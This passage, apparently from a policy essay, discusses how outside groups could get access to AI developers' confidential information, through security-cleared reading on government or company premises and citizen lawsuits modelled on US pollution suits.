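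Access to information is the hardest part to copy for AI. Every additional reader of a developer's secrets could leak them, and Anthropic has already refused to show them to a parliamentary committee. A group's technical staff could pass a security check and read the material on government premises. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for some auditors, who would read it on the company's premises. The group's staff could not publish what they saw, but they could ask a court to make the agency act.

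American law already lets citizens sue companies that pollute rivers. Those lawsuits often rest on discharge reports that the polluters must file and anyone may read. A right to sue an AI developer would be much less useful to a group that had seen only a redacted report.
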